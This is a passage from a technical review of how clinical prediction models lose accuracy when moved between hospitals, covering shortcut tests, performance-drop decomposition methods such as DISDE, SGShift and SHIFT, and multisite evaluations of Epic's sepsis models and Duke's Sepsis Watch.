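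A 2026 study of The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection of tumour data from many medical centres, deliberately recreated this kind of accident as a test. The researchers added cases of only one class from a centre to the training data, then checked whether the model assigned that class to everything from the centre. If it did, it had learned to recognise the centre and use it to predict the label.

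The same design would work for clinical notes. Suppose a team has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative notes from several hospitals, and wants to know whether models trained with its method would rely on the writing habits of hospital C. It could train one model on these notes, a second with 200 positive notes from C added, and a third with 200 negative notes from C added instead. It would then run all three on notes from other positive and negative patients at C and compare the log-odds. If the models learn to associate the hospital with the label, the second will give higher log-odds than the first and the third will give lower ones, even for patients whose notes clearly support the opposite label.

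The advantage over a simple drop is that all three models are tested on the same patients, so harder cases, different labels and missing codes affect them equally and can't explain a difference between them. The team must allow for the extra positives, which raise the overall odds of a positive label by a factor of 1.2 and so raise predictions everywhere by about 0.18 in log-odds. The model may also learn something real from C's positive notes about the kind of patient C treats. As a control, the team could add 200 positive notes from a different hospital with similar patients. If predictions at C rise just as much, C's own habits are not responsible for the rise.

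The test evaluates a training method, rather than a model already in use, under the worst possible mix. A method that fails might still produce a sound model from balanced data, because the hospital's habits would then not help predict the label. The result matters most for teams whose data are close to this extreme, as when a specialist centre supplies nearly all the patients with a rare disease and general hospitals supply the rest.

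## Tracing a performance drop to its causes

When a model makes more errors at a new hospital, part of the increase may come from a different mix of patients. Suppose the only input is whether a case is mild or severe. At the source site, 20% of cases are severe. At the new site, half are severe, and the model also makes more errors on severe cases than it did at the source site.

| | Error on mild cases | Error on severe cases | Share of severe cases | Overall error |
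|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source site | 10% | 30% | 20% | 14% |
| Source error rates with the new site's mix | 10% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| New site | 10% | 50% | 50% | 30% |

The error rises by 16 points, from 14% to 30%. Reweighting the source site's error rates to the new site's mix of cases gives 20%, so the change in mix (covariate shift) accounts for 6 points. The other 10 points come from a change in the relation between severity and outcome (concept shift). The model gives every severe patient the same prediction, so its error rate on them can change only if their outcomes change.

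These figures depend on the order of the calculation. If we change the error rates first and keep the source site's mix, the overall error rises from 14% to 18%, and changing the mix then adds 12 points. Concept shift now accounts for 4 points instead of 10, because extra errors on severe patients raise the overall error more when there are more severe patients. Both orders are valid, so a decomposition needs a convention, and published methods use different ones.

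All the methods below need some labelled cases from the new site and an error measure that averages over individual patients, such as the misclassification rate or the Brier score. AUROC compares pairs of patients, so an analyst who wants to explain a drop in AUROC has to choose another measure first.

### Comparing the records that both sites have

Some records at a new hospital may be unlike any at the source, for example because they contain a test that the source never ordered. There is then no source error rate to compare with. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by making the comparison on a *shared distribution*, which gives most weight to records that are common at both sites. Their method is called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). If p(x) and q(x) are how common a record x is at the source and at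 the new site, its share is proportional to

p(x) × q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

DISDE then splits the rise in error into three parts:

- **Harder familiar cases:** the source error rates averaged over the shared distribution, minus the source site's overall error.
- **Changed relation:** the new site's error rates minus the source's, both averaged over the shared distribution.
- **Unfamiliar cases:** the new site's overall error, minus its error rates averaged over the shared distribution.

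In the example, the shared distribution has 68% mild and 32% severe cases, and the three parts are 2.3, 6.3 and 7.3 points. The first and third parts, which come from covariate shift, total about 9.7 points. Cai and colleagues warn that the boundary between those two is somewhat arbitrary.

DISDE trains a classifier to tell the sites apart because p(x) and q(x) can't be calculated directly for a record with many variables. If the sites supply equal numbers of records, each source record is weighted by the classifier's estimate of the chance that it came from the new site, and each new-site record by the estimated chance that it came from the source site. A record that could only have come from one site therefore gets almost no weight. If nearly all records are like that, the estimate of the changed relation depends on a few unusual patients.

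Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on census data, using shifts they had built themselves. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The researchers had left education out of the inputs, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. DISDE attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. Adding education and retraining on West Virginia data alone raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

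An apparent concept shift can come from a variable missing from the inputs. In hospitals, that variable could be unrecorded severity, as in Shahin and colleagues' example of two hospitals where the biology is the same but death rates differ.

In another experiment, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, and DISDE attributed most of the drop to unfamiliar cases. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were only over-represented, DISDE attributed a larger share of the drop to harder familiar cases, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. These results show that dividing the drop this way can help identify a useful repair, at least when the data is a table with few variables and the drop has one main cause.

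### Sharing the drop among causal mechanisms

Another option is to average over every order of calculation, as SHAP does for the words in a note. In the example of mild and severe cases, the mix accounts for 6 or 12 points depending on the order, so it gets the average, 9. The changed relation accounts for 10 or 4 points, so it gets 7.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extends this to many components. Each component is a *mechanism*, the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. One mechanism might be the distribution of ages, and another the distribution of vital signs given age. The method reweights source cases to estimate how the model would perform if only some mechanisms had changed. It then averages the effect of changing each mechanism over all the orders in which the mechanisms could be changed. These average effects add up to the whole drop.

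The analyst has to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. Zhang and colleagues show why with a model that predicts Y as a fixed multiple of X. If the multiple is 0.9 and the averages of X and Y both rise from 0 to 10 at a new site, the mean squared error rises by 1. The whole increase is due to the change in X if X causes Y, but to the change in Y if Y causes X. Medical records contain both causal directions. Low blood pressure can be an effect of sepsis, but it can also cause the sepsis *label* if a hospital's labelling rule uses blood pressure.

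The method also assumes that the data include every variable in the graph. This assumption is hard to meet in a hospital, where severity and staff concern are only partly recorded.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care, which they moved from four hospitals in the American Midwest to four in the South. They had removed many older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known shift. The Brier score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older Midwestern patients and retraining reduced the drop in performance by 36.6%. The similarity of the two percentages is encouraging, but the true share is unknown because the hospitals also differed in other ways. With only 250 patients from the South available, the targeted repair did better than retraining on those patients or on the merged data.

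A synthetic experiment comes closer to detecting shortcuts. A hidden yes-or-no variable predicted the label with 90% accuracy at the source, and two of the model's three inputs partly revealed it. When the researchers changed only the link between the hidden variable and the label, the method correctly attributed the whole change in accuracy to that link. However, the researchers had put the hidden variable in the graph and given the method its values, so the experiment shows that the method can measure the damage from a cue that someone has already named and recorded.

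### Finding the variables

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, identify the variables behind a performance drop without a causal graph. Their method first splits the drop into parts due to changes in baseline variables such as age and sex, in the other inputs given those variables, and in the outcome given all the inputs. It then measures how well a hypothetical shift in one or a few variables would explain why accuracy changes more for some kinds of patients than for others. It averages these results over combinations of variables to give each variable a score.

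They applied it to a model that predicts readmission within 30 days from 4 demographic variables and 16 diagnosis codes. Accuracy fell from 70% on general patients to 53% on patients with heart failure, mainly because of covariate shift. Both groups came from the same safety-net hospital (one that treats people regardless of their ability to pay), so the model moved between populations, not sites.

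Nearly every variable differed significantly on average between the two groups, so comparing the inputs would have been little help. The decomposition scored two diagnoses highest: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental or substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because over 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. Feng and colleagues add that a difference in diagnosis rates can reflect either the patients themselves or how staff document them. More training data may help if the patients differ, but a difference in documentation may require changing how staff keep records.

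SGShift, a method for tables of named features, looks only for concept shift. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, keep the source model fixed and use labelled cases from the new site to learn a small correction:

log-odds at the new site = log-odds from the source model + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₚxₚ

Each x is an input and each δ is its correction. A penalty keeps most corrections at zero, so the nonzero ones show which inputs' relation to the outcome has changed. In COVID-19 records, the method showed that respiratory failure was less strongly associated with hospitalisation after the Omicron variant appeared.

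The stock phrase from the theory section shows what SGShift could do for a known shortcut. At site A, adding the phrase to a note raises the model's log-odds by 2.77. The ideal correction for the phrase is −2.77 at a site where it is unrelated to the label, and −5.55 at a site where the association is reversed. The genuine content needs no correction at either site.

A non-zero correction still doesn't show that the model relied on the phrase. If the phrase was uninformative at the source but predicts the label at the new site, SGShift should select it even though the source model ignored it. Comparing the correction's sign with the result of the edit test helps distinguish the two cases, because a shortcut that has stopped working needs a correction in the opposite direction to the edit's effect.

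Two variants address other sources of error. One fits an extra correction shared by both sites, so that flaws in the source model are less likely to be mistaken for shifts. The other adds *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the inputs that preserve the correlations among them but have no link of their own to the outcome. The method selects an input only if it stands out from its copy, which limits false discoveries.

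### Finding the patients

An average can hide a serious problem in one group of patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a framework that tests for such groups. The user first chooses the minimum group size and loss of accuracy that matter. SHIFT uses part of the data to find a group that seems to have lost more accuracy than this because of covariate or concept shift, then checks the finding on the rest. If the loss is confirmed, SHIFT tests whether a shift in a few variables could explain it.

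In those further tests, SHIFT flags a variable when the data *fail to reject* it as an explanation. A flagged variable is therefore only a candidate for investigation, and a small sample can leave many variables flagged.

In the best case study, Singh and colleagues moved a readmission model for heart failure patients from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital. Average accuracy fell by 6.1 points, but it fell by 15.4 points in a group that made up 41.8% of patients at the new hospital. The number of emergency department visits was the leading candidate cause for both covariate and concept shift. When they checked the data extraction, they found that the two hospitals' data had produced this count differently. After they corrected the count, the test no longer showed a significant loss from covariate shift in any group.

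This is a good result because it led to a specific fault that someone could fix without retraining the model. The two hospitals defined emergency visits differently. The model was not necessarily relying on a shortcut, since emergency visits may be a sound predictor when both hospitals count them the same way. Singh and colleagues note that patients at safety-net hospitals use emergency departments for very different reasons, which offered another plausible explanation. An investigator who accepted it without checking further would have missed the extraction fault.

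The correction may not explain the whole drop. The readmission rate was 12.4% at the academic hospital and 18.5% at the safety-net hospital, so even a rule that never predicts readmission would be 6.1 points less accurate at the second site. A non-significant test after the correction also doesn't show that accuracy recovered.

Different methods can also attribute a performance drop to different variables. Feng and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both studied neural networks that predict public health insurance, trained on people in Nebraska and tested on people in Louisiana. The hierarchical decomposition ranked income as the most important variable behind the concept shift, while SHIFT identified demographics as a group. The samples and models were not identical, and the hierarchical method treats age, sex and race as baseline variables, so it could not have identified them. Even so,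 the disagreement is a reason to treat an identified variable as a possible cause that needs further checking.

### Why the split does not identify a shortcut

Covariate shift and concept shift can each occur with or without a failed shortcut. A different model might predict discharge from notes. At site A, half of the notes contain a written plan, which is right 90% of the time. The model follows the plan when there is one and otherwise uses the clinical content, which is right 70% of the time. Whether a surgeon writes a plan has nothing to do with the patient. The model's accuracy is 80% at site A but 70% at a hospital where surgeons enter plans in a separate form.

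DISDE would attribute this whole drop to covariate shift, because notes without a plan were just as hard at site A. When the stock phrase disappears, the drop is mostly concept shift, because notes without the phrase now have different outcomes than at site A. A missing phrase suggests a negative label there, so the model now predicts a negative label for everyone.

The table gives the DISDE split for these cases, with the two covariate parts added together. The last row shows a model without a shortcut. Site A's patients are split evenly between a form of the disease that this model recognises 90% of the time and one that it recognises 70% of the time, while the new site has only the second form.

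| What changes at the new site | Accuracy, site A / new site | Covariate shift, points | Concept shift, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plans disappear | 80% / 70% | 10 | 0 |
| Stock phrase disappears | 80% / 50% | 4 | 26 |
| Stock phrase stays but is unrelated to the label | 80% / 50% | 4 | 26 |
| Easy form of the disease disappears | 80% / 70% | 10 | 0 |

The first and last rows are identical, although only one involves a shortcut. A change in treatment could also produce a large concept shift in a model that uses sound physiology. Editing the notes can distinguish the two cases in which accuracy falls to 70%. Deleting the written plans from site A's notes lowers the first model's accuracy there to 70%, which reproduces the drop without any data from the new site. No similar deletion would reproduce the drop for the model that recognises forms of disease, because it doesn't rely on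 such a phrase.

### When the input is a long sequence

Most of these methods were built for tabular data, and the case studies above used a few dozen variables at most. A patient's record may contain thousands of events or several pages of notes. The analyst therefore has to run the decomposition on a shorter representation of the record, and the choice of representation can change the result.

One option is an *embedding*, a model's internal state for the record. DISDE works on embeddings, but rich embeddings often make hospitals easy to tell apart, which leaves little overlap. For example, if the site classifier gives 950 of 1,000 source records a 1% chance of coming from the new site and the other 50 a 50% chance, those 50 records carry 72% of the weight. They are worth reading because they may come from unusual patients or be nearly empty.

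The embedding also determines what counts as a changed relation between features and labels. Cai and colleagues compared two classifiers of land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. For the ordinary classifier, most of the drop in performance came from a change in the distribution of its internal features. The other used adversarial training to make the features look alike in both periods. This reduced the part of the drop due to changed features but increased the part due to a changed relation between features and labels, and the classifier did no better on the later images. Hiding the hospital from a health-record model could have the same effect, in which case a small covariate term would be poor evidence that the model had become more robust.

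Embeddings also have no named parts that could explain a loss of accuracy. Singh and colleagues detected such losses by running SHIFT on embeddings of online comments, each a list of 768 numbers, but explaining them requires concepts chosen in advance, such as whether a comment mentions a religious group. The causal method can treat a whole image or record as a single variable, but it can then show only that the inputs changed or that their relation to the label changed.

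The other option is a hand-made summary, with entries such as the number of blood tests at night, the length of the notes and whether a phrase appears. Its entries have names, but a change in anything left out can look like concept shift, as education did in Maryland. In the written-plans example, a summary of only the clinical content would make all 10 points of covariate shift look like concept shift, because the error rate for the same content is 20% at site A and 30% at the new site.

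An analyst who suspects a cue can therefore check it by running the decomposition with and without it in the summary. If adding the cue moves most of the loss from concept shift to covariate shift, a change in how often the cue appears probably accounts for the drop. The check can miss cues like the stock phrase, which produce mostly concept shift even when the summary includes them. Adding too many local details also brings back the overlap problem, so it makes sense to add them one at a time.

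### Choosing the next test

A decomposition is most useful for deciding what to check next, since each result leaves a different set of explanations open.

| Result | What could explain it | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly harder familiar cases | More difficult patients, or fewer records with a helpful cue | Remove suspected cues from source records and see whether the error rises to the new site's level |
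| Mostly unfamiliar cases | New patient groups, unknown codes or a new template | Count the events the model discards, match the codes, then label a sample of the unfamiliar records |
| Mostly a changed relation | Different definitions, different treatment, a missing variable or a cue that has changed its meaning | Compare extraction code and label rules first, then fit SGShift and edit the inputs it selects |
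| A large loss in one group | A fault in one variable, or patients who are hard to predict anywhere | Check how both sites record the leading variables, then train a local model and compare it on the same group |
| Too little overlap to tell | Local vocabulary or an overly detailed embedding | Repeat with a coarser summary and report how many records carry most of the weight |

The parts of a performance drop can cancel out, so they are worth checking even when the total is close to zero. In the opening example, if only 5% of the new site's cases were severe, the error would be 12%, lower than the source site's 14%, even though the model would still get half of the severe cases wrong.

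## Sepsis prediction models in use across hospitals

Sepsis scores are the best-documented case of prediction models in everyday use at many sites. Hundreds of American hospitals run the same one, made by Epic Systems, and several have published how well it works for them. Sepsis is also a good condition for studying shortcuts because clinicians who suspect it order a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics, often before the patient meets any formal definition of sepsis. These orders are already on the chart when the model runs, so a model that uses them can score well by detecting the clinician's suspicion. Staff learn little from such a prediction.

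The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, including antibiotics, and keeps the weights small. Version 2, released in 2022, is a gradient-boosted tree model. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Sepsis Watch, from Duke University's health system, is a deep learning model that combines fixed facts about a patient with changing measurements, so it is the closest of the three to a sequence model.

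Neither Epic model is a large sequence model, so findings about them apply to sequence models of health records only by analogy. A model that reads every order as a token has at least as much opportunity to learn from clinicians' reactions, but the Epic studies can't show that it does. The same tests can also be used on sequence models, because they need only the times of the predictions and orders.

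### The first Epic model

In 2021, a University of Michigan team tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at its own medical centre. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert in almost one hospitalisation in five and still missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them isn't necessarily a failure to transfer. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and set its onset as the time when a clinician intervened. A model trained on that label learns to predict when clinicians will act. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and did not credit the model for alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.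 Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on a definition he considered imprecise.

Two years later, *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems of a very sick patient, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. That difficulty would lower any model's score, whether or not the model relied on a shortcut.

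The first version also did poorly in two county emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits there. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the median lead time was 0 minutes, and half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun. The reported sensitivity within six hours was 14.7%, but this excludes 1,703 septic patients whose alert fell outside that window. With them included, only 10% of patients with sepsis had a timely alert.

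The lead time of zero is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because the alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart. A score could have crossed the threshold an hour before anyone saw it.

### Cutting off predictions when clinicians act

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested more directly whether the first version depended on clinicians' suspicions. Their test works like this:

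1. **List the actions that suggest suspicion.** The Michigan list was antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests.
2. **Score the model as usual,** using each patient's predictions up to the time they met the sepsis criteria.
3. **Remove every prediction made after the first listed action,** and score the model again.
4. **Do the same with a control model** that never sees clinicians' orders, and compare the two falls.

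In 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, the model's AUROC was 0.87 for all predictions up to discharge, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and 0.47 for those made before the first action. The 0.87 does not measure how well the model predicts sepsis, because it includes scores calculated after patients already had sepsis.

Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it mostly followed the clinicians. But the control model, which used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits and had no orders among its inputs, also fell, by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. Cutting off the predictions removes orders, but it also removes the hours in which a patient gets worse and laboratory results come back. Septic patients had a median of 22 orders on record at the first action and 79 when they met the criteria.

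The extra 0.06 is therefore a better guide than the full 0.15 to how much Epic's model relies on orders, but it is still rough because the model may also have lost laboratory results that the control never used. Kamran and colleagues also compared patients with similar amounts of data. Epic's model still did worse before the first action, but the gap shrank as more data became available.

The way the study summarised each hospital stay may also have contributed to the fall. Each patient's score was the highest one before the cut-off. An earlier cut-off leaves a septic patient with fewer scores, while a patient who has neither sepsis nor any listed order keeps the whole stay. Suppose the scores were pure noise, each drawn independently. If a septic patient has n scores and another patient has m, the chance that the septic patient has the highest one is

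n / (n + m)

Patients met the sepsis criteria after a median of 5 hours, or 15 scores at one every 20 minutes. The median stay without sepsis was 86 hours, or 258 scores. With those numbers, a model that gave random scores would have an AUROC of about 0.05. Real scores for the same patient change slowly, so the effect must be much smaller, but it could explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5. When patients have such different numbers of scores, a model that is only guessing may not have an AUROC of 0.5.

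A small fall is also hard to interpret. Staff may show concern before the first listed action, for instance by measuring vital signs more often, and the cut-off would not remove the measurement counts discussed in the data audits. If the definition of sepsis requires treatment, the test also leaves out cases that clinicians missed.

An edit test that removed only the antibiotic order would be more specific. It would be particularly easy for the first Epic model, a logistic regression, because the change in log-odds can be calculated directly from the weights on the antibiotic inputs.

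### Version 2 at four health systems

The second version did much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own historical data. Michigan and Oregon each contributed one academic referral centre, Emory contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth contributed a safety-net hospital in Cleveland.

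| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians acted | Median lead over clinicians, hours | Sepsis that began in the emergency department | Median number of scores per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 | 39% | 93 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 | 44% | 83 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 | 72% | 16 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 | 60% | 11 |

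Here, "acted" means the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Version 2's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers moved the cut-off to that point. They also ran version 1 silently on the same patients, and its AUROC fell more. Because the definition and cut-off were also the same for both models, this comparison is the best evidence that version 2 depends less on clinicians' reactions.

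At some sites, though, the cut-off hardly moved. At Michigan, the model's median lead was 7.3 hours over the sepsis criteria and 7.1 hours over the clinicians, which suggests that the two events often came close together. If so, the test removed few predictions and could not have lowered the AUROC much. The test was stricter in Oregon, where the corresponding leads were 10.3 and 3.4 hours, and the AUROC fell most there.

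The lead times describe only the patients the model caught when its threshold was set at each health system to catch 60% of septic patients. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that used another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Even with local thresholds, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours.

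The study also left out patients who became septic in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic says the model is unreliable for them. This removed 30% of septic encounters at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The speed of a hospital's laboratory therefore affects which patients are included in the evaluation.

Version 2 was live during the study, so its alerts may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that later counted towards the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues argue that this effect was not large, since sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels. But the hospitals had previously used alerts from version 1, so the historical rates may reflect some of the same effect.

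### Changing the definition of sepsis

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) avoided this feedback by hiding the scores from clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. The study ran a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters and compared its predictions with three definitions of sepsis. The model had been trained to predict Sepsis-3, a definition common in research. The other two were SEP-1, which is used for official reports on hospital quality, and the Adult Sepsis Event, a public-health definition.

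| Definition | What starts the clock | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Culture or antibiotics | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | The earliest of culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Changing the sepsis definition shifted the AUROC by 0.09 for the same model and encounters. It also changed which result looked best, because AUPRC was highest for Sepsis-3, the most common of the three outcomes.

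Dutta and colleagues then repeated the Michigan test, removing predictions made after orders for cultures, intravenous antibiotics or lactate. Cutting off at cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event. This offers little reassurance, because both definitions place sepsis onset no later than the culture or the antibiotics, so the ordinary AUROC already excluded nearly all the predictions the test was meant to remove. SEP-1 gives a fairer test because neither order determines its onset time, and under that definition the AUROC fell slightly.

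The lactate result is harder to interpret. For Sepsis-3, counting only predictions made before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, yet the study's discussion reports no significant degradation under any definition. The AUPRC also rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Removing late predictions should not make a model more precise, so the mix of patients probably changed too. If the analysis kept mainly patients who had a lactate order, they would have been sicker and harder to rank, which would lower the AUROC, and more of them would have had sepsis, which would raise the AUPRC.

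A change of patients alone could explain the fall in AUROC to 0.75. In the same study, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was also 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, without any cut-off at clinicians' orders. The fall is therefore a reason to investigate whether the model relies on lactate orders, but doesn't establish that it does. Researchers could settle the question by using the same patients in both calculations and giving patients without sepsis matching cut-off times.

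Sites that use the Sepsis-3 definition can still time its onset differently. In Massachusetts, onset was the time of the culture or antibiotics, whereas in Houston it was when a score for organ failure rose by two points. Both onset times may be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. Eight cases is a small sample, and sepsis is easier to recognize in a survey about sepsis than on a busy ward. Still, a warning four hours before Sepsis-3 onset may come after a good clinician would have started treatment.

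### One score per patient or one per prediction

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals, where staff did not see the scores. The paper is a preprint, but its design comes closest to the direct-transfer design from the section on second sites.

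The *patient-level* AUROC was 0.86, based on one score per patient. For septic patients, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest of the whole stay. The *prediction-level* AUROC was calculated at each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and averaged only 0.62. It measured how well the highest score from the past two hours predicted whether sepsis would begin in the next eight.

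In the patient-level method, which scores count depends on who became septic. For septic patients, the method discards false alarms more than eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, and those who went home quickly had few chances to trigger a false alarm. At one score every 15 minutes, eight hours contain 32 scores and 4.7 hours contain about 19, so by the noise formula, independent noise would reach an AUROC of 0.63. But real scores are far from independent, and many patients became septic within their first eight hours in hospital.

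The patient-level figure is closer to measuring whether the model ever flags the right people, and the prediction-level figure to measuring whether a particular alert deserves attention. At the same threshold, there were about 6 false alerts for every true one at the patient level and 24 at the prediction level. When the researchers silenced each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one, as some hospitals do, the AUROC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm could then suppress the alert that would have come just before sepsis.

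The 0.62 is much lower than other prediction-level results for version 2, which were 0.84 in Massachusetts for sepsis within eight hours and 0.75 to 0.86 at the four health systems for sepsis within four hours. Local training may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so the higher rate of sepsis early in a stay could not raise the score. In Hendel's data, the hour of stay alone gave an AUROC of 0.728. Starting two hours after admission also excludes the period when alerts were most frequent.

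### Sepsis Watch in a community setting

Duke's Sepsis Watch has performed better after being moved to a new health system. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 and the AUPRC from 0.177 to 0.252. The paper concludes that the model is portable across different places and populations.

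The result shows that a model from an academic centre can rank patients well in community emergency departments. But this task is easiest in emergency departments, because most visitors clearly don't have sepsis. In Massachusetts, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.90 for predictions made in the emergency department and 0.76 for those made in intensive care. We therefore can't infer much about how well Sepsis Watch would work on a ward from its high scores in four emergency departments.

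They also can't show how the model achieves its ranking. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* lists medication among the model's changing inputs, so the model could in principle use clinicians' reactions. Those reactions may be much the same at Duke and Summa, in which case a shortcut based on them would still work after the move. A useful next test would be to cut off predictions at the first order and include a control model that doesn't see medication.

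Using the model may also change the data that later versions train on. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, warn that Sepsis Watch can prompt treatment for patients who would not have developed sepsis. A later version trained on those records may learn from actions that the earlier version caused.

### Why the results differ between hospitals

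Three main explanations remain for the differences between sites: reliance on clinicians' actions, the outcome definition and case mix. The four-system study of version 2 is best for comparing them because the researchers used one definition and one method throughout.

Reliance on recorded orders probably doesn't explain much of the difference between the systems. Without the cut-off at clinicians' actions, their AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. With it, they ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, so the gap between the best and worst system stayed at 0.10. Earlier signs of concern, such as extra measurements, could still contribute to the difference.

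Results can easily differ between separate studies because of how each defines sepsis. The four systems used the same written definition, but it required a culture and antibiotics, so a hospital that orders these readily will label more mild or doubtful cases as sepsis than one that waits. Such a difference would be a concept shift even if both hospitals ran identical code.

Case mix looks like the most important of the three. Version 2 did worst at the two referral centres, where patients stayed longer and a larger share of sepsis cases began after patients left the emergency department. The nine-hospital study of the first version found a similar pattern. The clearest evidence comes from one health system, where the same model had an AUROC of 0.92 for emergency patients who went home and 0.75 for those who were admitted.

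The patient-level method probably doesn't explain the gap in AUROC between the four systems. The number of scores per patient does fall as the AUROC rises, but the gap was just as wide when the researchers evaluated individual predictions over four hours, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.86.

Before trying a formal decomposition, the systems could check the case-mix explanation by reporting results separately for admitted and discharged patients. They could also run each other's tuned models, Michigan using MetroHealth's version on its own patients and MetroHealth using Michigan's, without sharing any records. If both versions score about 0.82 at Michigan and 0.92 at MetroHealth, the difference comes from the patients or their labels. If each version performs clearly better at its own site, it has learned something specific to that site during tuning, and the orders would be a sensible place to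 look first.
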